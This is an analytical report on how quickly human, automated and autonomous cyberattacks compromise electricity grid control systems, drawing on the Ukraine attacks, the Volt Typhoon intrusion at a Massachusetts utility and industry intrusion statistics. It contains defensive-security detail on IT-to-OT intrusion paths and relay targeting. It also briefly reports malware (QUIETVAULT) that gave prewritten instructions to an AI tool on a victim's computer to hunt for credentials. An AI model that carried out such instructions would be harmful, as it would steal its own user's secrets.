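# How quickly autonomous cyberattacks could compromise electricity grid control systems

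## How a grid is controlled and what "compromise" means

An electricity grid is the system of power stations, lines and substations that generates electricity and carries it to customers. Computers run most of it. Operators in a control centre use them to monitor the flow of electricity and to open or close switches many kilometres away. An intruder who takes over those computers may be able to do the same, and attackers in Ukraine have cut off customers' power this way. How long it takes to compromise a grid, and how much of that time an AI system working without human direction could save, depends heavily on how "compromise" is defined.

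*Electricity Grid Cybersecurity* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, divides the grid into generation, transmission and distribution. Power stations generate electricity, transmission lines carry it over long distances to the regions that need it, and distribution lines deliver it to homes, shops and factories. Substations, which contain transformers and switches, connect these stages. In the United States, mandatory federal cybersecurity standards cover generation and transmission, but distribution utilities generally fall outside them and answer to state or local bodies. An intruder breaks into one company, or into a supplier that serves several, rather than the whole grid at once, because the US has thousands of separate utilities.

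### From the control centre to the breaker

Suppose an operator wants to take a line out of service for repair. She selects a circuit breaker, a heavy switch that can interrupt the current, on a diagram of the network and commands it to open. The diagram is part of the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software, which operators use to monitor and control distant equipment. A control server sends her command to the substation by cable, radio, telephone line or satellite. A remote terminal unit (RTU) at the substation, which passes measurements and commands between equipment and the control centre, relays it to the breaker. The breaker opens, and the diagram shows the change once the new reading arrives. The 2023 guide to securing such systems from NIST, the US standards institute, gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples of how often a control centre collects readings. Field equipment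 sends alarms without waiting for the next scheduled collection.

Many sites also have programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which are small industrial computers that repeatedly read sensors and control equipment. A PLC can keep a local process running without an operator's attention. Power stations usually have their own control system, which exchanges data with the grid's SCADA system so that output follows demand.

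Some faults require a faster response than people can give, so devices called protective relays respond automatically. When a relay detects a fault, such as a tree falling on a line, it opens a breaker to disconnect the affected equipment. NIST puts relays in a class of devices that mostly carry their own programming and can act without instructions from the control centre. Relays may therefore disconnect a line or a transformer before a malicious command can damage it. But a modern relay is also a small computer, which the control server can query and command directly in some systems, so attackers can target the relay too.

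Large systems often have a second control centre as a backup. NIST also advises utilities to design systems that can switch from full automation to manual operation, in which staff travel to the substations and work the switches themselves.

### Two kinds of network, and the gap between them

A utility's IT network consists of the computers, servers and accounts it uses for office work such as email, billing and planning. Its operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor and run physical equipment, including everything described in the previous few paragraphs.

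NIST puts the life of office equipment at three to five years and that of OT at 10 to 15, sometimes longer. An office can restart a server at lunchtime, but a utility may have to plan an OT outage days or weeks ahead, so it installs security fixes late or never. Many older devices were not designed to be connected to a network. GAO notes that many cannot check whether a command comes from a legitimate user, and that some keep no record of the commands they receive. Protecting such equipment therefore depends in large part on keeping unauthorized users off the network. The software also gives some protection because it is unfamiliar to people trained on office computers, and GAO says an attack may therefore require unusually specialized knowledge.

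Intruders were easy to keep out when control systems were isolated from other networks. Utilities then connected them to office networks so that managers could get production data and engineers could diagnose remote substations without travelling there. NIST recommends placing a buffer zone with firewalls between the two, so that no traffic passes directly from the office network to OT, and using separate accounts for each. Some utilities also install gateways that let data leave the OT network but not enter it.

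In practice, IT and OT are often poorly separated. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, found poor separation in 81% of its assessments, according to *Launched* (2026), the announcement of its yearly review. Of all the incidents it has ever responded to, 73% involved stolen credentials for remote-access services or for the intermediate machines through which staff enter the OT network. Both figures describe Dragos's own customers, who span many industries and some of whom called because something had already gone wrong, so the percentages do not apply to the average grid operator. A company can't say with confidence how separate its networks are without a central inventory of the points where outsiders could connect remotely. In a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, 31% of respondents had no such inventory, according to the summary that Dragos (2025)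 published.

The gap also contains servers that store past measurements for the office to read, and others that support the engineers who program the controllers. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, which covers Dragos's findings for 2025, reports that disruption often came through such boundary systems. An attacker may therefore stop industrial operations without accessing a PLC.

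### Four events under one name

News reports and official statements use "compromise" for at least four different events.

The mildest form of compromise is a foothold in a utility's office network. An intruder gains access to one computer or account, for example because someone opens a malicious attachment or a password leaks. The utility may lose correspondence and customer records, but electricity keeps flowing. The foothold is still useful to the intruder because office machines may hold credentials and documents that help the intruder reach the OT systems.

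An attacker can skip the office network altogether by going straight to an exposed device. Some industrial equipment accepts connections from anyone on the internet. GAO describes attackers who in 2012 used automated tools to find one manufacturer's devices online and infect them. An intruder can reach such a device very quickly, but the value of that access depends on what the device does. In March 2019 an attacker exploited a known flaw in an internet-facing firewall at a utility serving parts of California, Utah and Wyoming. The firewall rebooted over a ten-hour period, and the control centre lost contact with remote sites for about five minutes. GAO lists the case as a loss of visibility, and no power cut followed. A single supplier's access may reach many more devices. In 2015 a solar company remotely updated the software on 800,000 customers' inverters, and a national laboratory later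 identified that sort of remote access as a weakness.

An intruder controls a control centre when they can send commands that field equipment carries out. An intruder who can only see the screens can learn how the network behaves but cannot operate any equipment. NIST also distinguishes operators' loss of view from their loss of control, and adds the case in which false readings lead them to take the wrong action themselves. Even full control of a centre extends only to the equipment it commands.

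In a blackout, customers lose supply. Opening breakers at a few substations will cut power to the areas they feed, but the wider grid has defences against local losses. Operators run it so that it can withstand the loss of a key generator or line, and if supply still falls short, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to prevent a total collapse. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry into the North American blackout of 2003, describes both practices, which did not prevent that blackout.

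Officials and experts whom GAO interviewed for its 2021 report expected attacks on distribution systems to have local effects, but none knew of an assessment that confirmed this. In 2019, GAO reported that, according to federal assessments, attacks could cause widespread outages, but the scale was uncertain. A blackout can also happen without an attacker taking over a control centre. NIST describes a sequence in which a communications network fails and operators can no longer see the state of the grid, a large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads.

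### Where the clock starts and stops

A hypothetical attack on a distribution utility shows how much the measured time to compromise depends on where the measurement starts and stops. At 9:00 on 3 March an employee opens a false invoice, which gives an intruder access to her laptop. At 9:25 the intruder moves to a second office machine, then spends weeks reading files and collecting passwords. On 10 June the intruder uses a stolen maintenance account to enter the OT network, and by 12 August has worked out how the substations respond and can operate their breakers.

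The first malicious command goes out at 18:00 on 20 September, and a district loses power two seconds later. Operators see breakers opening that nobody in the control room has touched, and by 18:03 they know that an intruder is in the control system. By 18:08 the outage has reached its peak of 30,000 customers. Crews drive out, close the breakers by hand, and reconnect the last street at 22:00.

| Interval | Clock starts | Clock stops | In the invented attack |
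|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | Initial access, the attacker's first foothold on any machine of the target | Movement onto a second machine | 25 minutes |
| Dwell time | Initial access | Discovery of the intruder | 201 days |
| Time to control | Initial access | Ability to send commands that equipment obeys | 162 days |
| Time to effect | First harmful command | Physical consequence, such as an outage | 2 seconds |
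| Recovery time | Physical consequence | Restored service | 4 hours |

Three accounts of the same attack could give different times and all be correct. A newspaper could report that hackers blacked out a town in eight minutes, the utility's investigators could describe an operation of more than six months, and a security company could include the 25-minute breakout in its annual statistics.

Breakout time and dwell time are established terms in the security industry. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that breakout time for criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. Dwell time is the number of days an attacker is present before being detected, as Reed (2023) explains on an IBM security blog. Time to control and time to effect are working labels, and they are the most directly relevant to a grid.

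The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on investigations during 2025 by Mandiant, a Google-owned company. It gives a median of 22 seconds between one criminal group's initial access and a second group also having access. Median dwell time was 14 days across all investigations, but 122 days in espionage cases and also 122 days in cases of North Korean IT workers hired under false pretences. None of these figures measures how long anyone took to gain control of grid equipment.

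A long dwell time is weak evidence that an attack was hard, because it includes any time the intruder spends waiting after becoming able to strike. In the invented case, the intruder was able to strike on 12 August but waited another 39 days, perhaps for an order. The start of the dwell time can also be uncertain. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, which Mandiant describes as standard. If this utility did the same, its oldest record would date from 22 June, after the intruder had entered the OT network, and investigators might mistakenly report an intrusion of three months. The end often depends on somebody noticing the intruder. According to Help Net Security, 30% of Dragos's 2025 cases began with operational staff reporting odd behaviour rather than with an alert.

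Recovery time ends when power is restored, but the computers may take much longer to recover. In the SANS survey that Dragos summarised, 19% took over a month to remediate an incident. None of the five clocks includes what the attacker did before 3 March, such as choosing the utility, studying its type of equipment and writing tools. For an attack on unusual machinery, that preparation could be the longest stage, and outsiders rarely learn how long it took.

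### Automated, AI-assisted and autonomous attacks

An attack can be fast without AI. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can spread without anyone controlling it. A scripted payload can send commands to substation equipment faster than anyone could type them. In both cases, the programmer chose the steps in advance. If the program encounters equipment the programmer did not expect, it either fails or continues with the same steps anyway.

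When AI helps a human attacker, the person still decides what to do next. A language model may draft a false invoice, explain an unfamiliar manual or write code, and the person reads the result and acts on it. The work goes faster, but it still stops when the person sleeps.

In an autonomous attack, software chooses and carries out the steps without human direction, though a person may have picked the target and started the program. The software checks the result of each action and tries another route when one fails. A worm also runs unattended, but it doesn't adapt in this way. In the invented attack, a simple script could have sent the commands of 20 September. But finding out what to send and getting into a position to send it took the 162 days up to 12 August, and a script written in advance could have done little of that work at a utility its author had never seen.

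The evidence from 2025 mostly describes attacks directed by people. Mandiant found that attackers used AI to save time on reconnaissance, deception and writing malware, but it still traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures. The 22-second hand-off it reported between attack groups happens because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, by prior arrangement. CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" than in 2024, but that label describes the attackers and doesn't specify how much the AI decided.

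Some cases fall between the categories. Mandiant investigated a credential-stealing program, QUIETVAULT, that looked for an AI tool already installed on the victim's computer and gave it prewritten instructions to search for passwords and access keys. The model had some freedom in how it searched, but the malware's author had set the goal in advance, so QUIETVAULT is closer to a script with an AI component than to an autonomous attacker.

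## The attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015, 2016 and 2022

Attackers cut electricity in Ukraine through its grid control systems in December 2015, December 2016 and October 2022, and defenders stopped another attempt in April 2022. Security companies attribute all four attacks to Sandworm, a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence, or to a team closely linked to it. The attacks show roughly how long skilled people need to go from compromising an office computer to controlling a circuit breaker, although investigators could not establish every date.

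### December 2015: people at the controls

At about 15:35 on 23 December 2015, attackers began disconnecting substations run by Kyivoblenergo, a regional electricity distributor. Thirty of them stayed disconnected for three hours. The attackers struck two other distributors within half an hour of the first, and about 225,000 customers lost power. These figures come from *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a report by the SANS Institute and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information.

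The attackers opened the breakers manually, over remote connections. According to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, several attackers operated breakers at more than 50 substations. They mostly did this by taking over the operators' workstations with remote-access software that the companies had installed themselves. The operators could not use their mice or keyboards but could watch on their screens what the attackers were doing.

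The attackers also tried to slow the repair. They wiped computers, changed passwords and corrupted the firmware of devices that carry commands to substations. Thousands of calls jammed one company's customer line. At another company, half an hour before the first breaker opened, an attacker scheduled the main data centre's power to shut off later that day.

E-ISAC and SANS date the attackers' entry to more than six months before the blackout. ICS-CERT found several rounds of malicious emails to Ukrainian companies, the earliest from March 2015, but could not confirm that they led to the blackout. The attackers collected passwords from the office networks and used them to enter the OT networks through the connections that staff used for remote work, which seem to have required only a password.

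None of the three companies monitored its control network in the way ICS-CERT recommends. The US team interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations, and the only one that monitored its network this way suffered no physical effects. One organisation is weak evidence that monitoring helps, but in another case the attackers created accounts weeks before the blackout, and monitoring would have revealed them.

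The day of the blackout is much better documented than the months before it, but the evidence still has gaps. The US team ICS-CERT says in the public version of its alert that it relied on interviews and could not independently review the technical evidence. SANS saw some of that evidence and rated the cyberattack as confirmed, but had no recordings of network traffic from the day. The number of substations affected is also uncertain. E-ISAC and SANS counted at least 27 and thought the true number was higher. *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015* (2025), a case study from the US Energy Department's CyOTE programme, gives more than 50, but it draws on public information and so does not independently confirm ICS-CERT's figure.

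### December 2016: a program with a preset time

A year later, at 23:53 on 17 December 2016, a substation of the national transmission operator, Ukrenergo, lost power. This time malware sent the commands. The Slovak security company ESET named it Industroyer, and Dragos named it CRASHOVERRIDE. The malware's link to the blackout was at first an inference, which ESET rated highly probable, according to E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Malware Reportedly Used* (2017).

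Joe Slowik of Dragos later obtained logs from the attack. According to his *Anatomy of an attack* (2018), the attackers may have got in through malicious emails as early as January 2016 and were in the office network by October at the latest. At 01:28 on 1 December, they created two accounts on a machine connected to the control network, gave the accounts privileges and switched off the machine's logging, all within about a minute. Slowik takes the speed as a sign that they used a script.

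The logs then show little until 12 December, when the attackers spent about two hours looking around from a server inside the control network. Another script tried a single password on more than 100 machines, addressing each by name. The attackers kept surveying the network and checking their access until 15 December. Around 16 December they started copying the malware to their chosen machines, and it was in place by the next evening. The blackout came just over two weeks after their first recorded entry into the control network.

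Industroyer consisted of a launcher and several modules, each for a different type of grid communication. The launcher waited until a time set in its code, then started a module that opened circuit breakers. Two hours later, the launcher ran a wiper, a program that deletes files and disables the computer. UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024) calls the resulting blackout the first known to be caused by malware designed to attack a grid autonomously. In this report's terms, the malware was automated rather than autonomous, because people had chosen its targets, steps and timing in advance.

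The blackout lasted about an hour and cut Kyiv's electricity consumption by one-fifth, according to Haji's *Industroyer*. UC Santa Cruz instead says it affected one-fifth of the city's residents. The share of consumption lost doesn't show what share of people lost power, because factories and offices use electricity too, so the number of customers affected remains unknown.

### 2022: a failed attempt and a blackout during missile strikes

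In April 2022, weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers tried to black out part of Ukraine with Industroyer2, a new version of the Industroyer malware. They had scheduled it to disconnect substations on the evening of 8 April. CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, dated the first break-in to February 2022 or earlier, in an analysis quoted in Claroty's *Industroyer2 Variant Surfaces in Foiled Attack Against Ukraine Electricity Provider*. Government specialists found and stopped the attack with help from ESET and Microsoft, Security Affairs reports.

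The attackers had also planted wipers for several kinds of computer. ESET's *Industroyer2* (2022) says they planned the attack for at least two weeks. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, explains in its summary *INDUSTROYER2 malware used against Ukrainian energy supplier* that this figure comes from when the malware was compiled (turned from code into a working program), two weeks before the date set for the attack. The planning may have taken longer, since the compiling date doesn't show when the attackers began writing the malware.

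The October 2022 attack succeeded in causing an unplanned outage. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes Mandiant's investigation. Mandiant found the earliest trace of the attackers, from June 2022, on an internet-facing server, but did not find out how they got in. They may have had access to the SCADA system for up to three months before they used it. On 10 October they ran commands that probably opened breakers at the victim's substations. Russian missiles were striking energy sites and other infrastructure across Ukraine at the same time.

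This time the attackers sent the commands through a function of the victim's own SCADA software instead of using special grid malware. Two days later they wiped computers in the office network but not the SCADA system, although they had earlier tried to remove their traces from it. Mandiant suspects this was because separate teams were poorly coordinated.

### The published times

The table applies the clocks defined earlier to the four attacks. Most of the values are bounds, because investigators could usually date the first trace of an intruder but not when the intruder became able to operate equipment.

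| | December 2015 | December 2016 | April 2022 | October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Three distribution companies | One transmission substation | One regional energy company | Substations of one unnamed organisation |
| Initial access | Probably spring 2015 | Between January and October 2016 | February 2022 or earlier | June 2022 or earlier |
| Time to control | Unknown; about nine months at most if the March emails let the attackers in | Unknown; between about one month and almost a year | Unknown | Unknown; the attackers may have reached the SCADA system about a month after their first trace |
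| Time to effect | Unknown | Unknown | No effect | Unknown |
| Customers affected | About 225,000 | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Recovery time | Three to six hours | About one hour | Not applicable | Unknown |

The six-hour figure comes from Insurance Journal's *Hackers Caused Ukraine Outage with Malware & Remote Power Cut* (2016) and refers to Prykarpattyaoblenergo, a distributor in western Ukraine. The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023) describes the October 2022 outage only as temporary. Missiles hit the grid on the same day, so it would be hard in any case to tell which customers lost power because of the hackers.

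The time to effect is unknown for all three attacks, but it was probably short, since a breaker interrupts the current as soon as it opens. For 2015, it also depends on which command counts as the first harmful one. At the company where the attacker scheduled the data centre's shutdown in advance, the time to effect could be half an hour or almost zero.

The recorded times for the 2016 attack don't match exactly. One copy of Industroyer had a start time of 22:27 UTC (00:27 in Kyiv), about half an hour after the outage began. Slowik gives that time as an example, so another copy may have started earlier. Alternatively, one of the clocks may have been wrong.

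### Work, waiting and chosen dates

A faster attacker can shorten only the part of these months that was spent working. In 2015 the attackers had a lot of work to do. They had to learn to operate three different control systems, one at each distributor, and they wrote the software that ruined the substation devices. E-ISAC and SANS are confident that the attackers also tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

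But the attackers may not have spent all the time between March and December preparing to attack the grid. The malicious emails were part of a wider campaign against many Ukrainian organisations, and E-ISAC and SANS could not tell whether the attackers wanted a blackout from the start or decided on one after seeing which organisations they had got into. The attackers also struck three companies within half an hour, so they may have been ready to attack one or two of them earlier and waited until they were ready for all three.

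The logs of December 2016 make it easier to separate the time the attackers spent working from the time they spent waiting. The surviving logs show little activity in the eleven days after 1 December, but by 12 December the attackers had a list of more than 100 machine names and a password to try on them. Slowik concludes that they had been exploring the network in the meantime. They hardly waited once the malware arrived, running it within a day or so. They had also planned beyond the first outage, since a module they compiled before it had a start time of 20 December.

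The October 2022 attack is the clearest case of attackers waiting. A file in their toolkit is dated 23 September, 17 days before the outage. Proska and colleagues think the attackers may have held the finished tool back for a particular moment, but lacked the evidence to link the timing to the missile strikes. If so, working faster would have lengthened the wait without bringing the outage forward.

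The attackers also chose the date of the April 2022 attack, which they set for a Friday evening, but defenders stopped it in time. An attacker who plants malware and then waits gives defenders a chance to find it. Two of the blackouts fell in the second half of December, as did the 29 December 2025 attack on Polish energy sites described in CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, but three attacks are too few to show that attackers prefer that season.

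### Why automation did not bring a bigger blackout

The automated attack in 2016 was fast but affected one substation for about an hour, whereas the manual attack in 2015 affected more than 50 for up to six hours.

The 2015 and 2016 attacks were both limited by the number of substations the attackers could reach, which a faster payload would not have increased. Manual operation was fast enough in 2015 for a handful of people to get through dozens of substations in an afternoon. Industroyer, the malware used in 2016, worked only from a machine that could already communicate with the equipment, and only with the right module for that equipment. Most modules also needed a site-specific list of targets. The attackers had to gain this access and prepare the modules and lists before Industroyer could save them any time, and according to SecurityWeek, they compromised fewer systems than they had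 intended.

Automation might help attackers more when they reuse a tool. *CRASHOVERRIDE*, Dragos' first report on the malware, warned that the malware's makers had built it as a framework for attacks on grids in other countries too. But two of its four communication protocols are rare outside Europe and parts of Asia and the Middle East, and Slowik notes that attackers would have to write a new module for the protocol North American operators typically use. When the malware reappeared in 2022, the attackers had cut it down to fit one victim.

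The outage may also have been only the first step in a larger plan. *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* (Greenberg, 2019) reports that the attackers opened every breaker at the station and had also brought a tool to disable protective relays. Dragos later argued that the relays were the real target. On this reading, the blackout would lead engineers to restore power quickly while the wiper had left them without their screens. If the relays no longer worked, the engineers would be sending current through equipment that could not disconnect itself from a fault. This might damage the equipment, and replacing a large transformer takes far longer than closing a breaker.

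The relay tool failed because a programming mistake made it send its traffic to the wrong addresses. The addresses were fixed inside the program, so the attackers could not have corrected them that night even if they had noticed the mistake. In 2015, a person at an operator's screen could see whether a breaker had opened and try again if it hadn't, but Industroyer had no comparable way to recover from programming errors.

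Dragos inferred the attackers' plan from their tools, and nobody outside the attacking group can confirm it. I am also wary of assuming that a working relay tool would have destroyed anything. Damage would also have required a fault or an overload while the relays were disabled, and engineers restoring power in the order the attackers expected.

### Recovery by hand

Ukraine's outages were short in large part because staff could run the grid without its computers. In 2015 the attackers ruined the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the distributors could not have closed the breakers remotely even after regaining control of their workstations, and they switched to manual operation. ICS-CERT found that the three companies had no plan for their control systems being used against them, but that they recovered quickly because they had experience with manual operation.

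Ukrenergo also switched to manual mode in 2016 and began to restore power within 30 minutes, according to Slowik's conference slides. This also reduced the effect of the wiper, which was set to run after a two-hour delay. If it ran on schedule, customers already had their electricity back by then.

Customers had power again in three to six hours, but the control systems took much longer to recover. When ICS-CERT updated its alert on 7 March 2016, 75 days after the first blackout, it still described all three distributors as working under constraints. Neither the companies nor the manufacturers could repair the ruined substation devices, so the companies had to replace them.

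Other countries may not recover as fast as Ukraine did. ICS-CERT warned that US infrastructure generally relies more on automation and would need a thorough plan for running or shutting down safely in such a case. E-ISAC and SANS saw nothing specific to Ukraine in the attackers' methods, but expected that a similar attack could have different effects elsewhere.

Manual recovery also has limits that these attacks didn't test. Crews can close a breaker but can't quickly repair a burnt-out transformer, and each company has a limited number of crews. E-ISAC and SANS rated the 2015 attack's effect on Ukraine's overall power system as low because it affected a small share of the country's customers for a few hours. Neither that blackout nor the one in 2016 set off a cascading failure.

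### How quickly the attackers prepared in 2022

Mandiant estimates that the attackers may have developed the OT part of the October 2022 attack in as little as two months. Mandiant counts from around July, when the attackers probably first reached the SCADA system, to the file dated 23 September. Proska and colleagues conclude that the group could probably build similar attacks on other manufacturers' systems quickly.

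That figure is not directly comparable with the much longer one for 2015, about nine months, which runs from the first known emails to the blackout. Measured in a similar way, from the first trace of the attackers to the outage, the October 2022 attack took at least four months. It could have taken much longer, since nobody knows when the attackers got in.

The attackers also did not move faster in 2022 than in 2016 once they were inside the control network. In 2016 they caused a blackout just over two weeks after their first recorded entry, whereas in 2022 they may have had SCADA access for three months. The difference is that in 2016 they seem to have written most of their grid malware before they entered, and it is unknown how long that took.

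After 2016, the attackers used less custom software. In 2015 they wrote code to ruin substation devices, and in 2016 they built a whole framework with several modules, a wiper and the relay tool. Industroyer2 was a reduced version of that framework, and in October 2022 the attackers relied mostly on the victim's own SCADA software. According to Mandiant, using software already on the system probably saved them time and resources. It also leaves defenders less to detect.

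Proska and colleagues point out that the later attacks also did less damage to control systems than those of 2015 and 2016, and they think the pace of wartime operations likely explains the change. So the attackers needed less preparation partly because they attempted less. A plan that included disabling relays or ruining field devices would have needed more preparation even in 2022.

Sandworm had also probably known the target's SCADA software for six years. Slowik found that the 2016 wiper searched for files from the same family of SCADA software that the attackers used to issue commands in October 2022. Two months is therefore an estimate for a practised, state-funded team working on a familiar system, and a team new to that system would have had to learn it first.

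## Long undetected access at a US utility, and what intrusion statistics measure

Unlike the attackers in Ukraine, who eventually used their access, a hacking group called Volt Typhoon spent most of 2023 inside a small Massachusetts utility without causing an outage. US agencies say the group works for the Chinese state, which China denies.

The utility, Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, serves two towns northwest of Boston. It operates no power stations and isn't part of the bulk electric system, the high-voltage network that links regions. On a Friday in November 2023, the FBI phoned to say that the utility was one of about 200 organisations Volt Typhoon had broken into. The general manager, Nick Lawler, was sceptical, partly because the caller wanted him to click on a link, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents utilities of this kind. Federal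 agents arrived the following Monday.

CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says* reports that the intruders found a weakness in a firewall, then stole login details and posed as an employee instead of installing malware. The network was flat, so an administrator's password opened all of it. Dragos, whose sensors the utility was installing at the time, lists the mixing of office and OT traffic among the network's problems, and traced the intruders' movements to machines close to the OT. Dragos said in SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* that they were after operating procedures and data on the grid's physical layout. Such data would help an attacker choose where to strike. According to CBS, they had not gained operational control when they were caught, so despite the long dwell time, the Littleton case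 does not show how long gaining control takes.

Dragos says the intruders were in the utility's systems for more than 300 days, starting in February 2023. The dwell time, which ends at discovery, must have been slightly shorter, because the FBI called at most 289 days after 1 February. The longer figure may include the month or so after the call, when federal investigators left the intruders in place to study their methods. Dragos also withheld details because of the continuing law enforcement work, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*, so outsiders can't tell how soon the intruders reached any particular machine.

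### Access kept for later

Volt Typhoon stayed in other organisations' networks for much longer. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported in a joint advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, that they had seen the group keep footholds in some victims' IT networks for at least five years. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, which published the same text, lists communications, energy, transport and water as the main sectors affected.

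Five years is far longer than the known preparations for any of the Ukrainian attacks, but it doesn't show that American utilities are harder to attack. The agencies concluded that the group was positioning itself on IT networks so that it could move to OT and disrupt services in a major crisis or conflict. On that reading, the group had no reason to act until a crisis came, but it had to keep its access working. The agencies, quoted in TechTarget's *CISA Volt Typhoon had access to some US targets for 5 years*, describe it returning to the same organisations over several years and repeatedly stealing fresh passwords.

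The Littleton intrusion therefore doesn't establish a minimum or maximum time for an attack. The intruders had not gained control after nine months, but there is no public evidence that they tried. It is also unclear how much they did in that time. Tim Haugh, a former head of the NSA, told CBS that the group gains access and then tries to lie dormant, without spending more time collecting intelligence. That fits poorly with the OT data the intruders were collecting at Littleton. Haugh may have been describing the group's usual practice, while Dragos was describing one victim.

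Dragos reports that in 2025 the group took configuration files and alarm data from engineers' workstations and investigated what makes industrial processes stop. Another group, which Dragos calls SYLVANITE, broke into organisations and passed the access to the first group. An attacker who has done this work in advance needs much less time once ordered to attack. In June 2025 a third group used a wiper against Israeli targets during a regional conflict, which Dragos cites as a rapid use of access gained beforehand. But wiping computers takes far less knowledge of the target than operating a grid.

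### How fast criminals move between machines

Intrusions by criminals are much faster. CrowdStrike reports that their average breakout time was 29 minutes in 2025. It calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. In one intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

The 29-minute breakout time is a mean, which a few slow intrusions can raise considerably, so the typical breakout may be faster. CrowdStrike's announcement doesn't give the number of intrusions. It attributes the acceleration to AI and mentions one criminal group that used AI-generated scripts to steal credentials faster, but it doesn't compare breakouts with and without AI. Criminals have also become faster by organising better. Mandiant timed hand-offs between groups at 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022, but found them in only 9% of its 2025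 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Attackers also exploit software flaws quickly. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings, estimates that the mean time to exploitation fell to minus seven days (Kutscher, 2026). The number is negative because attackers often use a flaw before the manufacturer has released a fix. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months before a fix could pull the mean below zero, even if attackers exploited most flaws after the fix came out.

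CrowdStrike states in its press release that attackers exploited 42% of vulnerabilities before public disclosure, but in its executive summary it gives 42% as the increase in such cases. One of the two statements is probably a mistake.

A faster exploit would have made little difference at Littleton, because a contractor had not finished installing a firewall update. Exploitation speed may matter even less inside an OT network. Dragos judged that only 3% of the OT vulnerabilities it assessed in 2025 needed immediate action. An intruder may not need a software flaw if they can reach older devices that don't check who sent a command.

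### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant's median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, but this figure combines attackers with opposite aims. Criminals who encrypt a company's files for ransom want the company to know. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers, so the attackers chose when the measured dwell time ended. Spies try to stay hidden, and their median was 122 days. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden access program that intruders install on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software, averaged 393 days.

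The median dwell time can therefore rise without any attacker or defender becoming faster or slower. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, double their share in 2024. Mandiant thinks the longer dwell time probably reflects the number of cases involving espionage or North Korean IT workers.

The most detailed figures for industrial networks come from a SANS Institute survey of 330 professionals, described in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025). Of these, 22% (about 73 people) said their organisation had had a security incident in its operational technology in the past year. Organisations detected 27% of the incidents within six hours and another 22% within a day. Detection took more than six months in 6% of cases, and in 13% the respondent didn't know how long it had taken. Organisations contained 65% of incidents within a day of detecting them.

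A Dragos press release gives a much longer time, an average dwell time of 42 days for ransomware in OT. The SANS survey implies a similar mean, even though about half of its incidents were detected within a day. Taking the middle of each time band, and 15 months for cases of over a year, gives roughly 40 days. A few very long cases account for most of that mean. The close match is partly coincidence, because the survey covers incidents of every kind and Dragos counted only ransomware.

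Dragos's chief executive says in Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* that organisations able to monitor their whole OT network detected and contained ransomware in five days on average. Dragos sells such monitoring, and companies that pay for it probably also have more security staff and better-separated networks. Five days is still a rough guide to what well-equipped defenders achieve, and it is far longer than a 29-minute breakout.

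| Measure | Typical value | Fastest | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals' breakout time (CrowdStrike) | Mean 29 minutes | 27 seconds | Intrusions in 2025, number not given |
| Hand-off between criminal groups (Mandiant) | Median 22 seconds | Not given | 9% of investigations in 2025 |
| Time from fix to exploitation (Kutscher) | Mean of minus seven days, estimated | Not given | Not given |
| Dwell time, all intrusions (Mandiant) | Median 14 days | Not given | Investigations in 2025, number not given |
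| Dwell time, espionage (Mandiant) | Median 122 days | Not given | Espionage cases among the same investigations |
| Detection time in OT (Christopher) | Median about one day | Under six hours in 27% of incidents | About 73 survey respondents with an incident |
| Ransomware dwell time in OT (Dragos) | Mean 42 days | Not given | Not given |

### What the samples leave out

Published dwell times include an intrusion only after somebody has found it, so a utility with an undetected intruder adds nothing to the average. If investigators discovered every remaining Volt Typhoon foothold tomorrow, the published dwell times would rise, even though defenders had improved. According to The Record, US officials said any count of the group's victims was probably too low.

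This gap is likely to be wider in OT. Only 13% of Christopher's respondents said they could see every stage of an attack, from initial entry to the effect on equipment, and Dragos found adequate OT monitoring in 46% of its assessments. In 56% of Dragos's penetration tests, testers misused tools already on the network without setting off an alert. Volt Typhoon works in the same way. The short detection times in the survey may therefore come largely from attacks that are hard to miss, such as ransomware, which was involved in 38% of the incidents.

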